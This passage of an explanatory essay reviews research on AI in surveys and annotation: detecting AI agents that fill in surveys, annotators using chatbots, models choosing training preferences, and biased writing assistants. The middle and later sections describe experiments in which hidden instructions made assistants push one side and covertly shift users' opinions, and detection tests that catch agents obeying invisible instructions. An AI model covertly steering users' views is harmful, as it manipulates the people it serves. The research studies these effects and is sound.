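The two problems also need different evidence. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain that recent warnings about AI in surveys fail to distinguish between AI-assisted people, agents that complete a survey when a person gives them the link, and agents that keep up an account on a survey platform by themselves, which is much harder. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have some interest in reassuring researchers, but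 the distinction is sound.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested seven sources of respondents. Their five best tests looked for signs such as inhuman typing patterns and obedience to instructions in invisible text. Of 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one test, so some failures are false alarms. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, not significantly different from the in-person rate, and 41% among respondents recruited from MTurk. The researchers note that these tests may miss people who only use AI to improve their own answers.

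For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found agents almost only on MTurk. Even there, the detected responses looked more like those of traditional bots than of language models. Gordon is a researcher at Prolific. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the company's checker correctly classified all 125 AI-completed surveys and all 124 human ones in a test.

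These figures seem to contradict each other only because they count different things:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simone Zhang and colleagues | People who said they had used AI for open-ended answers | 34% | not studied |
| Rilla and colleagues, pilot | People who copied or pasted anything on one page | 45% | not studied |
| Xu and Malkin | People whose pasting or own admission suggested AI use | 8% | 84% |
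| Grace Zhang and colleagues | Responses that failed any of five tests for agents | 6% | 41% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Responses that an automated check identified as agents | 1% or less | 11–16% |

AI agents that can complete surveys are getting cheaper to run. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran three freely available models on their own computer and paid only for electricity. For all nine agents they tested, open-ended answers distinguished the agent from humans better than timing or answers to rating questions did. Dropping open-ended questions because people use AI to answer them would therefore make bots harder to catch. However, the agents date from early 2026, and newer models may write more convincing answers.

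### What the rules say about AI

Prolific applies something close to the authorship test to every answer. In *Can I use AI assistance tools in my submission?*, it tells participants not to use tools such as ChatGPT unless a researcher asks them to, because the data must be "genuinely yours". The page makes no exception for fixing grammar or for people writing in a second language.

Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* suggests telling participants to answer in their own words and explaining why. It cites an experiment by Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues in which such a request cut AI use from 10.9% to 7.1%. It also recommends asking about specific experiences, such as the last time someone opened a social media app, instead of their general views on social media.

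Prolific has one automated check for bots and another for people using AI. The second looks at behaviour such as pasting and switching tabs, not at the words. Prolific reports 98.7% precision in testing, so nearly everyone the check flagged had used AI. Precision would normally be lower in a study where few people use AI, since there would be more honest people to flag by mistake. Researchers may leave flagged answers out of their analysis, but the guidance says that these techniques are not in themselves grounds for rejecting participants. In *What are authenticity checks?*, Prolific promises a manual review before it puts anyone's account on hold over such flags.

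Professional rules mainly address researchers who simulate respondents. Since June 2026, AAPOR's code has defined respondents as human beings, although a parent or other proxy may provide information for someone who can't. Members must label AI-generated cases and disclose any use of AI to collect or process data, and they must not call data created by AI a "poll" or "survey". The code's examples of AI-generated responses are all simulations, such as "digital twins", so it is less clear how the code applies to a real person who had ChatGPT rewrite an answer.

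In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, an AAPOR task force (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, May 2026) describes a simulated response as an approximation of what a person might say, not a direct observation of anyone. The task force sees some use for simulated responses in testing a questionnaire before people take it, but considers them very risky as a replacement for people.

### When the researcher's model writes the summary

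In some experiments, the researchers themselves use a language model. Respondents answer an open-ended question in their own words, the model condenses each answer into a short statement, and the respondents rate how far they agree with it. This lets researchers study whatever each person cares about and still get a numerical rating.

For "Confronting Core Issues", Yamil Velez and Patrick Liu asked people about a political issue that was important to them. GPT-3 turned each answer into an issue position, which the respondent rated. Because the positions came from people's own answers rather than a fixed list, the researchers could show each person arguments against a deeply held view and test whether this strengthened it.

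Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand used a similar method in "Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI" (2024). Their 2,190 American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence. Participants rated their belief in that summary from 0 to 100 before and after discussing the theory with the model. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months.

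A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims that the model made in these conversations and judged 99.2% of them true and none false. That validates the model's arguments but not its summaries of what people believed, for which both experiments relied heavily on the respondents' own ratings. Costello and colleagues excluded people from the main analysis if they rated their summary below 50.

A rating is a fairly weak check on a summary. Someone may give a low rating because the model misunderstood them or because they were never very sure. A high rating may partly reflect acquiescence, since the respondent is judging a single statement with no alternative. A summary can also get a high rating despite an omission, like the condition missing from the published values card.

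An inaccurate summary matters less in an experiment than in a poll. Costello and colleagues used the same sentence before and after the conversation and compared the change with that of a control group, so an inaccurate summary could not by itself produce the drop in belief. They also found a smaller drop in belief in unrelated conspiracy theories, which they measured with statements that the model had not written for each participant. A poll that used individual summaries to estimate how many people hold a view would have neither safeguard. Its respondents would rate different sentences, so a 90 from one and a 60 from another would not be comparable.

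Researchers still have the original answers, so they can have people check each summary against what the respondent wrote. They can't do this when respondents paste in finished AI text. Researchers can also make the statements comparable again by turning them into questions for other respondents. In "Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys", Velez uses a model to turn some respondents' open-ended answers into questions for later respondents, much as pollsters use a pilot survey to build a list of answer options.

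A model can also ask the questions and leave the answers to the respondent. Rothschild and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,200 people in which follow-up questions from an AI interviewer produced more specific and detailed answers. They warn that changing the questions from person to person makes answers harder to compare, and that a model may lead people towards an answer. But if the model only asks the night-shift worker what she would accept instead of the ban, any mention of permits comes from her.

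## How much of human feedback do annotators write themselves?

AI developers, like pollsters, collect both answers people write and answers people pick. In recently published training methods, annotators write little of the text a chatbot learns from. They mostly judge text that models have written, and in some methods a model does the judging too. When asked to write, some annotators paste in a chatbot's answer.

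### Five kinds of feedback

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to object to a ban on overnight parking. An annotator could contribute to the chatbot's training in five ways, listed here by how much of the answer the annotator writes:

1. Demonstration. The annotator writes a whole answer for the chatbot to imitate.
2. Edit. A model writes the answer and the annotator changes parts of it.
3. Written reason. The annotator leaves the answer alone but explains what is wrong with it, for example that it never mentions permits.
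4. Label. The annotator ticks a description from a list, such as "helpful" or "gives legal advice".
5. Choice. The annotator reads two answers by models and picks the better one.

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected demonstrations for its Llama 2 models by asking annotators to write answers that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless. It asked them to put harmlessness before informativeness if a prompt might lead to a problematic answer. Such answers pass the authorship test, but they may reflect what annotators thought Meta wanted more than what they would have told a friend.

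Edits can be even further from the annotator's own view. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA had one group of annotators comment on models' answers and another group edit the answers to match the comments. At first, many editors instead changed what they thought needed changing. The researchers counted these as bad edits, had the work redone, and used the bad versions to teach a model what to avoid.

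The comments left annotators more room for their own opinions. Each comment was supposed to be 50 to 250 words long and had to open with a verdict, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful", but annotators largely decided what else to discuss. The finished dataset has comments on 81,642 answers and edits of only 14,461.

### Choices endorse text that models wrote

When annotators choose between two models' answers, they endorse text they didn't write. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released 40,476 such comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, using answers from 17 models. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-step scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and gave a reason in 10 to 50 words. If a good answer would mention permits and neither answer does, the developer can't learn that from the choice. An annotator can point out the omission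 in the reason, but a standard reward model learns only from the choice.

Annotators could also decline to endorse either answer by marking both as invalid. NVIDIA dropped any pair that one or more annotators marked this way. This keeps invalid answers out of training, but it also removes the annotators' refusals from the data.

The researchers then kept the three judgements closest to each other and discarded the pair if even those differed by more than two steps. They report very high agreement between annotators (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce), but some of that agreement comes from this filter. An annotator who disagrees with the others on a coding question has often missed a bug, but one who disagrees about which of two stories is better may just have different taste.

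Even the strength of a preference may not be entirely the annotator's own. Annotators hired through Scale AI tended to express stronger preferences than those hired through Translated, which handled the multilingual questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to be decisive, though the multilingual questions may also have been easier.

### Models now do much of the choosing

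*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta combined choices and edits. Annotators talked with Meta's models, compared two answers at each turn, and rated how much better the chosen answer was on a four-level scale. For some prompts, they then edited the chosen answer to improve it. This gave Meta three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second, and the rejected one last.

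Annotators could produce the edited answer by changing the text directly, or by telling the model what was wrong and letting it rewrite its own answer. In the second case, a model wrote every word of the top-ranked answer. Models also wrote and selected many of the demonstrations that Llama 3 was trained to imitate. For each prompt, Meta had its reward model pick the best of 10 to 30 new answers. Human annotations made up only 2.4% of the multilingual examples.

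Several methods published since then use less human judgement. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 26 million pairs of answers. Annotators judged a small part of the data, and language models then labelled more of it, using the human judgements as examples. Most of the 26 million pairs came from a later stage without annotators.

Even where annotators judged the pairs, a model had drafted the criteria. For each pair, it listed the qualities a user would want and wrote a guideline for choosing between the answers. Annotators started from these drafts and could correct them.

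For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, nobody compared the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a "preference dataset" of 200,000 prompts, each with one answer from a large model and one from a much smaller model of the same family. The developers counted the large model's answer as the preferred one. People wrote some of the prompts, about a fifth of which came from a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

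Olmo 3's developers meant this step to improve reasoning, not to bring the model closer to human values, so they weren't presenting the pairs as human opinion. Still, a reader who sees the word "preference" could easily assume that the pairs record a person's preference. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, for the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, the developers added pairs in which GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing responses from a pool of 23 open models.

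*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that ranking answers by the size of the model that wrote them gave about the same results as having GPT-4o judge each pair, except on one chat benchmark. Developers who mainly want a more capable model therefore have little reason to pay people to choose between answers.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human choices to train a model that writes rubrics, or lists of marking criteria. Annotators choose between pairs of long research reports. The model writes a rubric for each question and earns a reward when the rubric ranks the reports as the annotators did. The rubrics then score new reports. An annotator might have preferred a report for its careful sourcing, but a rubric that ranked it higher for its clear headings would earn the model the same reward for matching the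 choice. A second model also grades the rubrics, but its grades don't reveal the annotator's reason.

Human judgement remains part of training. In 2025, Wang and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, despite having the strongest models.

### How often do annotators hand the writing to a model?

Even a demonstration can become an endorsement if the annotator secretly has a chatbot write it. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave the first well-known estimate of how often this happens. The researchers paid MTurk workers a dollar to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. The task resembles writing a demonstration and is tedious for a person but easy for ChatGPT.

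The researchers received 46 usable summaries. To detect AI use, they recorded keystrokes, including copying and pasting, and trained a classifier on human summaries from an earlier study and summaries they had generated with ChatGPT. The classifier rated 21 summaries (46%) as more likely AI than human, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely to be AI. The often-quoted range of 33–46% comes from these two figures.

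The margin of error is wider than this range because there were so few summaries, with 95% confidence intervals running from 20% to 61%. The keystrokes offer some support for the classifier. Five workers typed their whole summary without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five summaries as human-written.

The group repeated the task on Prolific in July 2023, this time working with researchers from Prolific and Microsoft. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025) estimates that workers used a large language model for about a third of the 161 summaries they wrote without any instruction about AI.

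These figures are out of date, since chatbots have become far better and more popular. Newer studies are mostly about surveys. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found significantly more AI-generated responses in studies run after 2022 than in earlier ones. In Xu and Malkin's mid-2025 survey, suspected AI use was about ten times as common on MTurk as on Prolific, so the platform seems to matter at least as much as the year.

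Researchers' reports are less precise but cover many more projects. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had paid crowds to write text, 44 had noticed AI use. The true share is probably higher, because AI use is easy to miss and the most experienced researchers noticed it more often, but people who had run into the problem may also have been more willing to answer. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

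None of these studies observed the specialists whom companies such as Scale AI recruit for AI developers. Those annotators often go through stricter selection than ordinary crowd workers, but they too may be able to save time by pasting in an answer.

### Do requests and obstacles work?

The second part of the Prolific study tested ways to discourage AI use. The researchers randomly assigned 720 workers to nine groups of about 80. Some workers read a direct request not to use AI, and some only a request to use their own words. Some saw the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy as text, and others couldn't copy or paste at all. An earlier version by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), with the same title, gives the results for each group. Here are seven of the nine:

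| Measure | AI use estimated by classifier | AI use admitted by workers | AI use by strict signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| Request to use own words | 28.5% | 13.2% | 4.4% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Abstract shown as an image | 21.5% | 10.4% | 2.6% |
| Copying and pasting disabled | 24.1% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Direct request and image | 15.9% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
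| Direct request and no copying | 15.8% | 9.1% | 0.0% |

The "strict signs" were impossibly fast work and leftover text from ChatGPT's web page. They miss many cases but rarely flag anyone wrongly. Prolific's advice to researchers uses this column's figure for the effect of a direct request. The classifier estimated a proportionally smaller drop in use from the same request, while admissions fell by four fifths. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but part of the request's effect seems to have been that people learned to keep quiet about their use. Combining a request with an obstacle worked best, cutting estimated use by almost half.

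The summaries didn't get better when workers used less AI. Those that the classifier attributed to AI kept more of the abstract's key terms (40% against 31%), and workers who read the direct request kept fewer. The AI summaries were also much more like one another. A developer who only wants good summaries might reasonably prefer the AI ones, but the original researchers were studying how people lose information when they summarise, so the AI summaries were useless to them.

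Obstacles can also lead people to give worse answers. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 people on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% still used AI. Another 29% or so gave worthless replies, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. About 14% left no keystroke record, which suggests that they tampered with the page. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving copy and paste enabled because disabling it made the data worse, though they suspect that this had more to do with MTurk than with the measure.

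Simply asking for answers without AI may work better on AI agents than on people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial browser agents to fill in the survey. Claude completed 17 of 30 surveys that lacked this request but refused all 30 that included it. Gemini refused every version. Perplexity's agent completed 7 of the 30 surveys that asked for no AI, but each time picked the option saying that it couldn't guarantee not to use AI.

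Researchers seem to rely on at least one bad clue to AI use, unusually fast work. Of the 44 in Velutharambath's survey who had noticed AI use, 28 named speed as a sign. Workers in the Prolific study who admitted using AI finished about 22% sooner, but Xu and Malkin's suspected users were, if anything, slower, with a median of ten minutes against six. They may have been doing several jobs at once.

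### Rules for annotators

Rules about annotators' use of AI differ between datasets that developers describe in almost the same words. For both HelpSteer3 datasets, NVIDIA prohibited annotators from using language models but encouraged them to check facts online. That amounts to an authorship test for judgements, because the annotator must reach the verdict and write the reason without AI. The rule is hard to follow now that search engines put AI-written summaries above their results.

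Skywork's rules allow much more. Annotators may consult search engines, leading chatbots and specialised models for mathematics or code. They tell a language model to run code to check whether it is correct. They may not rely on AI completely, and they remain responsible for the final judgement. Liu and colleagues "still consider this process 'human annotation'".

This is an endorsement test, and it is a sensible rule about responsibility. But a buyer who sees "human-annotated" on both datasets can't tell that in one of them the annotator may have asked a chatbot which answer was better and then agreed with it. Prolific's rule, which bans AI unless a researcher asks for it, is closer to NVIDIA's.

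Detecting AI text helps only if researchers act on it. Velutharambath and colleagues found that, among researchers who had noticed AI text in their data, 57% had excluded it, 27% had kept it with a label, and 14% had kept it without any special treatment (they could choose more than one answer). The data kept without special treatment may now be treated as human writing in someone else's training set.

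### Suggested labels pull annotators towards the model

A researcher can have a model propose the labels and ask people to check them, instead of banning AI. This is supposed to save time while leaving people in charge. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this approach in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations.

The main material was 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and Covid vaccination. Annotators read each quote and ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" or "Getting back to normal". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without help. The others saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested, in one of three forms:

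- a list of suggested tags below the quote
- the same list, with a note that the tags came from AI
- the suggested labels already highlighted among the answer options

The researchers also repeated the first version with suggestions from Llama 3.1, and with a second set of conversations from Boston.

Annotators were not faster with suggestions. On the New York quotes, they averaged 54 seconds per annotation without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. Some of the extra time went on a question about how useful the suggestions were, so the experiment doesn't prove that suggestions slow people down. Annotators who saw suggestions generally felt more confident and thought they understood the community better, but they failed basic comprehension questions about as often as those who didn't see them.

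Without suggestions, the majority of annotators agreed with 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested. When they saw the suggestions, they agreed with 81% to 87%, whichever form the suggestions took. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not make them noticeably more sceptical.

People stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. This can change a study's findings. Unassisted annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, while annotators with GPT-4's tags applied it to 19. A health department reading the second set of labels would think that far more residents had weighed the evidence before deciding about the vaccine.

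#### A model that helps to write its own exam

Researchers often use human labels as the correct answers when they test a model. A common score is F1, which combines precision (P, the share of the model's labels that are correct) and recall (R, the share of the correct labels that the model gave). The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). For example, if a model gives a label to 10 quotes, annotators give it to 12, and 6 quotes are in both groups, then P is 0.6, R is 0.5, and F1 is about 0.55.

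GPT-4 scored an average of 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The scores rose because the suggestions had shaped the labels that the researchers scored the models against, not because the models had improved.

The assisted labels aren't necessarily worse. With 20 labels to consider, people working alone probably overlook some that they would accept if reminded, and unassisted annotators often disagreed with each other. Schroeder and colleagues also used crowd workers with no special knowledge of the communities, and experts might resist the suggestions more. But we would need an independent set of labels to tell whether the higher score came from suggestions that helped people notice labels they had missed or from suggestions that swayed their judgment.

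### When is it enough to review a suggestion?

Reviewing a model's suggestion is easiest to defend when the annotator can check it against something other than their own opinion. Suppose a model labels an answer about a parking ban as "gives the correct deadline for objections". The annotator can check the deadline in the council's notice, so it doesn't matter who proposed the label.

For the label "sympathetic to people who work nights", the developer wants to know how the answer strikes this particular reader, and there is no notice to check the label against. Once the annotator has seen the model's suggested label, their reaction is no longer independent of it, and they may be unable to say how they would have reacted without it. If five annotators see the same suggestion, they can agree just because they all followed it, so their agreement is no longer good evidence that the label is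 right.

Many researchers make a similar distinction. Velutharambath and colleagues asked researchers when AI help was acceptable. Of the 120 who answered, about half named cases where it might be partly acceptable, such as polishing grammar, factual tasks, or having people verify AI drafts, and only 14 said it never was. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* proposes that anyone planning a study ask whether the data should represent human behaviour, preferences or opinions, and whether the variety of responses matters. AI use does the most harm when both answers are yes.

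A single preference comparison often involves both questions of fact and questions of preference. One answer to the parking question may have the right deadline, while the other has the wrong deadline but a kinder tone. An annotator could properly use AI to help check the deadline, but would still have to decide alone how much the tone matters. Skywork's method at least records how objective each comparison is and gives annotators different guidance accordingly.

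A checkable answer also helps only if somebody checks it. Annotators who are paid the same for a glance as for a careful look have a reason to accept a plausible deadline without opening the notice. A developer can discover this later by looking up the deadline, but has nothing to look up if an annotator has accepted a model's opinion about tone. For questions like tone, the developer therefore needs to ask for the annotator's opinion before showing them the model's.

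## Does writing with AI change the opinions people hold?

Annotators mostly go along with a model's suggested labels, but researchers can't tell from the labels alone whether anyone changed their mind, so they have to ask people what they think afterwards. An opinion shift is a change in a person's view, measured after they write with an AI system. It differs from distortion, where a draft misstates a view that may have stayed the same. In two large studies, people's opinions shifted towards the side that an AI writing assistant favoured. The researchers had deliberately biased those assistants, and there is much less evidence about ordinary ones.

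### An essay about social media

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment. It asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. They could accept a suggestion word by word with the tab key, ask for another, or keep typing.

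Hidden instructions made the model write in favour of social media for half of these people and against it for the other half. The researchers had to repeat the instructions throughout the text, because otherwise the model tended to follow a writer who argued strongly for the other side.

Five hundred other people then judged whether each sentence argued that social media was good, bad, both or neither. People who wrote alone argued that it was good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the assistant's side.

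Participants' opinions also shifted, but less than their essays did. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The researchers express such differences as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. For the essays, *d* was about 0.5, which means that, if the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an assistant went further towards its side than 69% of those who wrote alone. For the survey answers, *d* was 0.22 with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, so the equivalent figure is about 58%. Some people therefore apparently wrote things that they did not come to believe.

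Few participants let the assistant write their whole essay. They wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and accepted 11.5% whole from the assistant. Those who rushed followed the assistant more closely, but it also affected the essays of people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences.

Most participants did not notice the assistant's bias. Of those who probably agreed with it already, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Of those who probably disagreed, 30% said so, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced.

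Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their prior opinions only after the task, because people who have just stated a position may feel bound to defend it. Even these recollections leaned towards the assistant's side, by 14% of a standard deviation. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the groups' prior opinions should have been about the same. Most likely, some people misremembered what they used to think. If so, asking people whether an AI draft changed their minds is unreliable.

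### Five more public issues

A later study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), measured opinions in advance. It included two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the researchers compared three groups. One wrote without help, another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing, and the third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without an assistant. A survey afterwards asked for everyone's opinion of testing, among questions on unrelated topics included to hide the study's purpose.

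People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote without help. The scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. An average shift of that size could mean that almost half the group moved one step and the rest didn't move. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments.

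Roughly 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its words, but their opinions also shifted. They chose to ignore the suggestions, so they may differ from the rest of the group. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing would have started out more opposed to testing than average, which would make their shift towards it harder to explain by how they differed from the group.

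The second experiment had 1,097 participants, whose opinions the researchers had recorded weeks earlier. Each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, which leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the side its suggestions favoured, while those who wrote without it did not move.

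#### Warnings made no difference

The researchers expected people to resist the bias if they knew about it. They warned some participants before the writing task and told others afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

A writer who is warned that an assistant is biased still doesn't know which sentence to distrust or what the assistant leaves out. Science News compares the warning to the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that a warning might have to appear alongside each biased suggestion to work. Participants also had little reason to think they needed protection. About three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them.

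The 2026 study is stronger than the 2023 one because it covers more topics and, in its second experiment, measures opinions beforehand. But four of its six authors also worked on the earlier study, so it is not an independent replication.

### Judging suggestions before having ideas

For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written about social media with a biased assistant, to learn how suggestions affect people as they write. The interviewer replayed each person's session on screen, paused it when a suggestion appeared, and asked what they had been thinking.

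These writers began by searching their memory for experiences and arguments, as people usually do when they start an essay, but the assistant interrupted them with a suggested sentence within a second or two of a pause. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one said. "I'm reading the sentence." They then had to decide whether they agreed with it, which took less effort than coming up with something themselves. Many accepted any sentence that didn't contradict their views. They then reworded it or added an example from their own lives, but usually kept the suggested idea.

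One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media. The assistant kept suggesting points about fake news, harassment and mental health, and the participant accepted them because "they weren't wrong". Each point was fair, but together they turned the essay against social media.

The writers nonetheless felt in control because they could reject or change anything, though they could not choose which ideas the assistant offered. Two of them came to trust it so much that after a few sentences they pressed tab to accept its suggestions without reading to the end. Text accepted this way fails the endorsement test unless the writers read it later.

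#### Suggested topics turn up in people's own sentences

Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, 829 of them with an assistant. They sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as "addiction and distraction". If someone saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were 3.97 times as high. That would raise a topic that otherwise appears in 10% of essays to about 31%. When the researchers counted only text that people had typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise 10% to about 15%.

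Some of this link may come from writers influencing the suggestions, because the assistant continues what they have already typed. Someone who starts writing about addiction is likely to get a suggestion about addiction. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than those who wrote alone, and people with the favourable assistant wrote more about connections around the world.

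The time records are also consistent with the interviews. People accepted about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, and they had suggestions on their screens for nearly two minutes of a four-minute task.

This research explains how an assistant can change what people write about. It did not measure whether their opinions changed, so it is still a hypothesis that suggested ideas change opinions. If it is right, the night-shift resident in the parking ban example could lose the idea of permits without ever rejecting it. An assistant might suggest a sentence about working families just as she pauses to think about what the town should do instead. She might agree with the sentence, add a story about her own shifts, and move on.

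### Why would writing change an opinion?

Several explanations could account for the shifts, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | What happens to the writer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Learns arguments that they had not considered | A list of the same arguments should work as well |
| Self-perception | Infers their opinion from what they have written | The shift should depend on what the essay says |
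| Cognitive dissonance | Adjusts their opinion to fit an essay that conflicts with it | People who wrote against their earlier view should shift most |
| Biased scanning | Finds the assistant's side easier to bring to mind | People who accept no suggestions could shift too |
| Demand effects | Gives the answer that they think the researchers want | People who guess the purpose should shift most |

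New information can't easily explain the whole change in opinion, because the assistant changed opinions more than the list did. But people may skim a list at the start of a task and read a suggestion that appears where they are typing, so those who used the assistant may simply have read more of the arguments. Jakesch and colleagues also argue that new information should have changed the essays gradually, whereas the assistant's influence was visible from the first sentence.

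Self-perception, cognitive dissonance and biased scanning are all forms of self-persuasion, in which people convince themselves through what they write or think about. All three would explain why co-writing changes opinions more than a list does. People who accepted no suggestions may still have written about the suggested topics in their own words, as Bhat and colleagues found that people did, so self-perception and dissonance could apply to them even though their essays contained none of the assistant's words. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to separate these explanations.

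The most serious challenge is that participants may have changed their answers to please the researchers (a demand effect), which would mean that nobody's opinion really changed. Only about 14% of participants in the 2023 experiment suspected that it was about the assistant's influence on opinions. In the 2026 study, unrelated survey questions hid the purpose from participants who had not been warned, and most participants denied being influenced. It's hard to see how people could have moved towards the assistant's position to please the researchers if they didn't know it had one.

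The evidence doesn't rule out a milder version, in which someone who has just written four sentences in praise of standardised tests ticks a matching answer to seem consistent, without feeling any more convinced. Asking again a week later, in a survey with no obvious connection to the essay, would better test whether their opinion had changed.

### Do ordinary assistants have the same effect?

Commercial writing assistants don't usually have hidden instructions to argue for things like fracking. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong bias to see what was possible, and they expected most assistants in use to be less strongly and less consistently biased. An ordinary autocomplete may also produce suggestions that match the writer's opinion, as GPT-3 tended to do until the researchers prevented it. But their participants used the assistant only once, for a few minutes, while many people now use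 one every day.

One early study found no effect from an AI assistant that had no measurable bias. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Thiemo Wambsganss and colleagues looked for gender bias in peer reviews that students wrote in German with AI help. They found no significant bias in either the AI's suggestions or the students' writing.

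Hossain and colleagues tested a biased assistant against a neutral one. They had 123 students at a university in Bangladesh write career plans for imaginary graduates whose male and female versions differed only in name and pronouns. The share of sentences describing initiative or achievement was 12 percentage points higher for men than for women when students wrote alone, 24 points higher with the biased assistant, and 3 points higher with the neutral one. So a carefully instructed assistant may reduce a bias that writers already have. But the study measured only the career plans, so the students' own beliefs about men and women may not have changed.

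AI assistants can change what people write even when they haven't been told to take sides. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them an ordinary chatbot to use however they liked. Essays by people who used it heavily were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral. But these people chose how much to use it, and someone with no firm view on money and happiness has more reason to let a chatbot write the essay. As in the career-plan study, the result is about what people wrote, not whether their opinions changed.

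*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that comments by politically neutral Reddit users moved towards liberal positions after the release of ChatGPT. This is also a change in what people posted and can't show whether they had changed their minds.

The best evidence that ordinary models change opinions comes from conversations. For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six widely used models. Most discussed policies such as tax reform or emissions targets, while a control group talked about travel. Opinions on the policies shifted more among people who had discussed them, and by similar amounts for all six models. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the chatbot had changed their views, whereas most people who wrote with biased autocomplete denied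 any influence. Perhaps people notice an argument more easily in a reply than in a suggested next line of their own essay.

#### Do the changes last?

Researchers have done little to test whether opinion shifts from co-writing last. The 2026 study measured only short-term effects, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was probably temporary.

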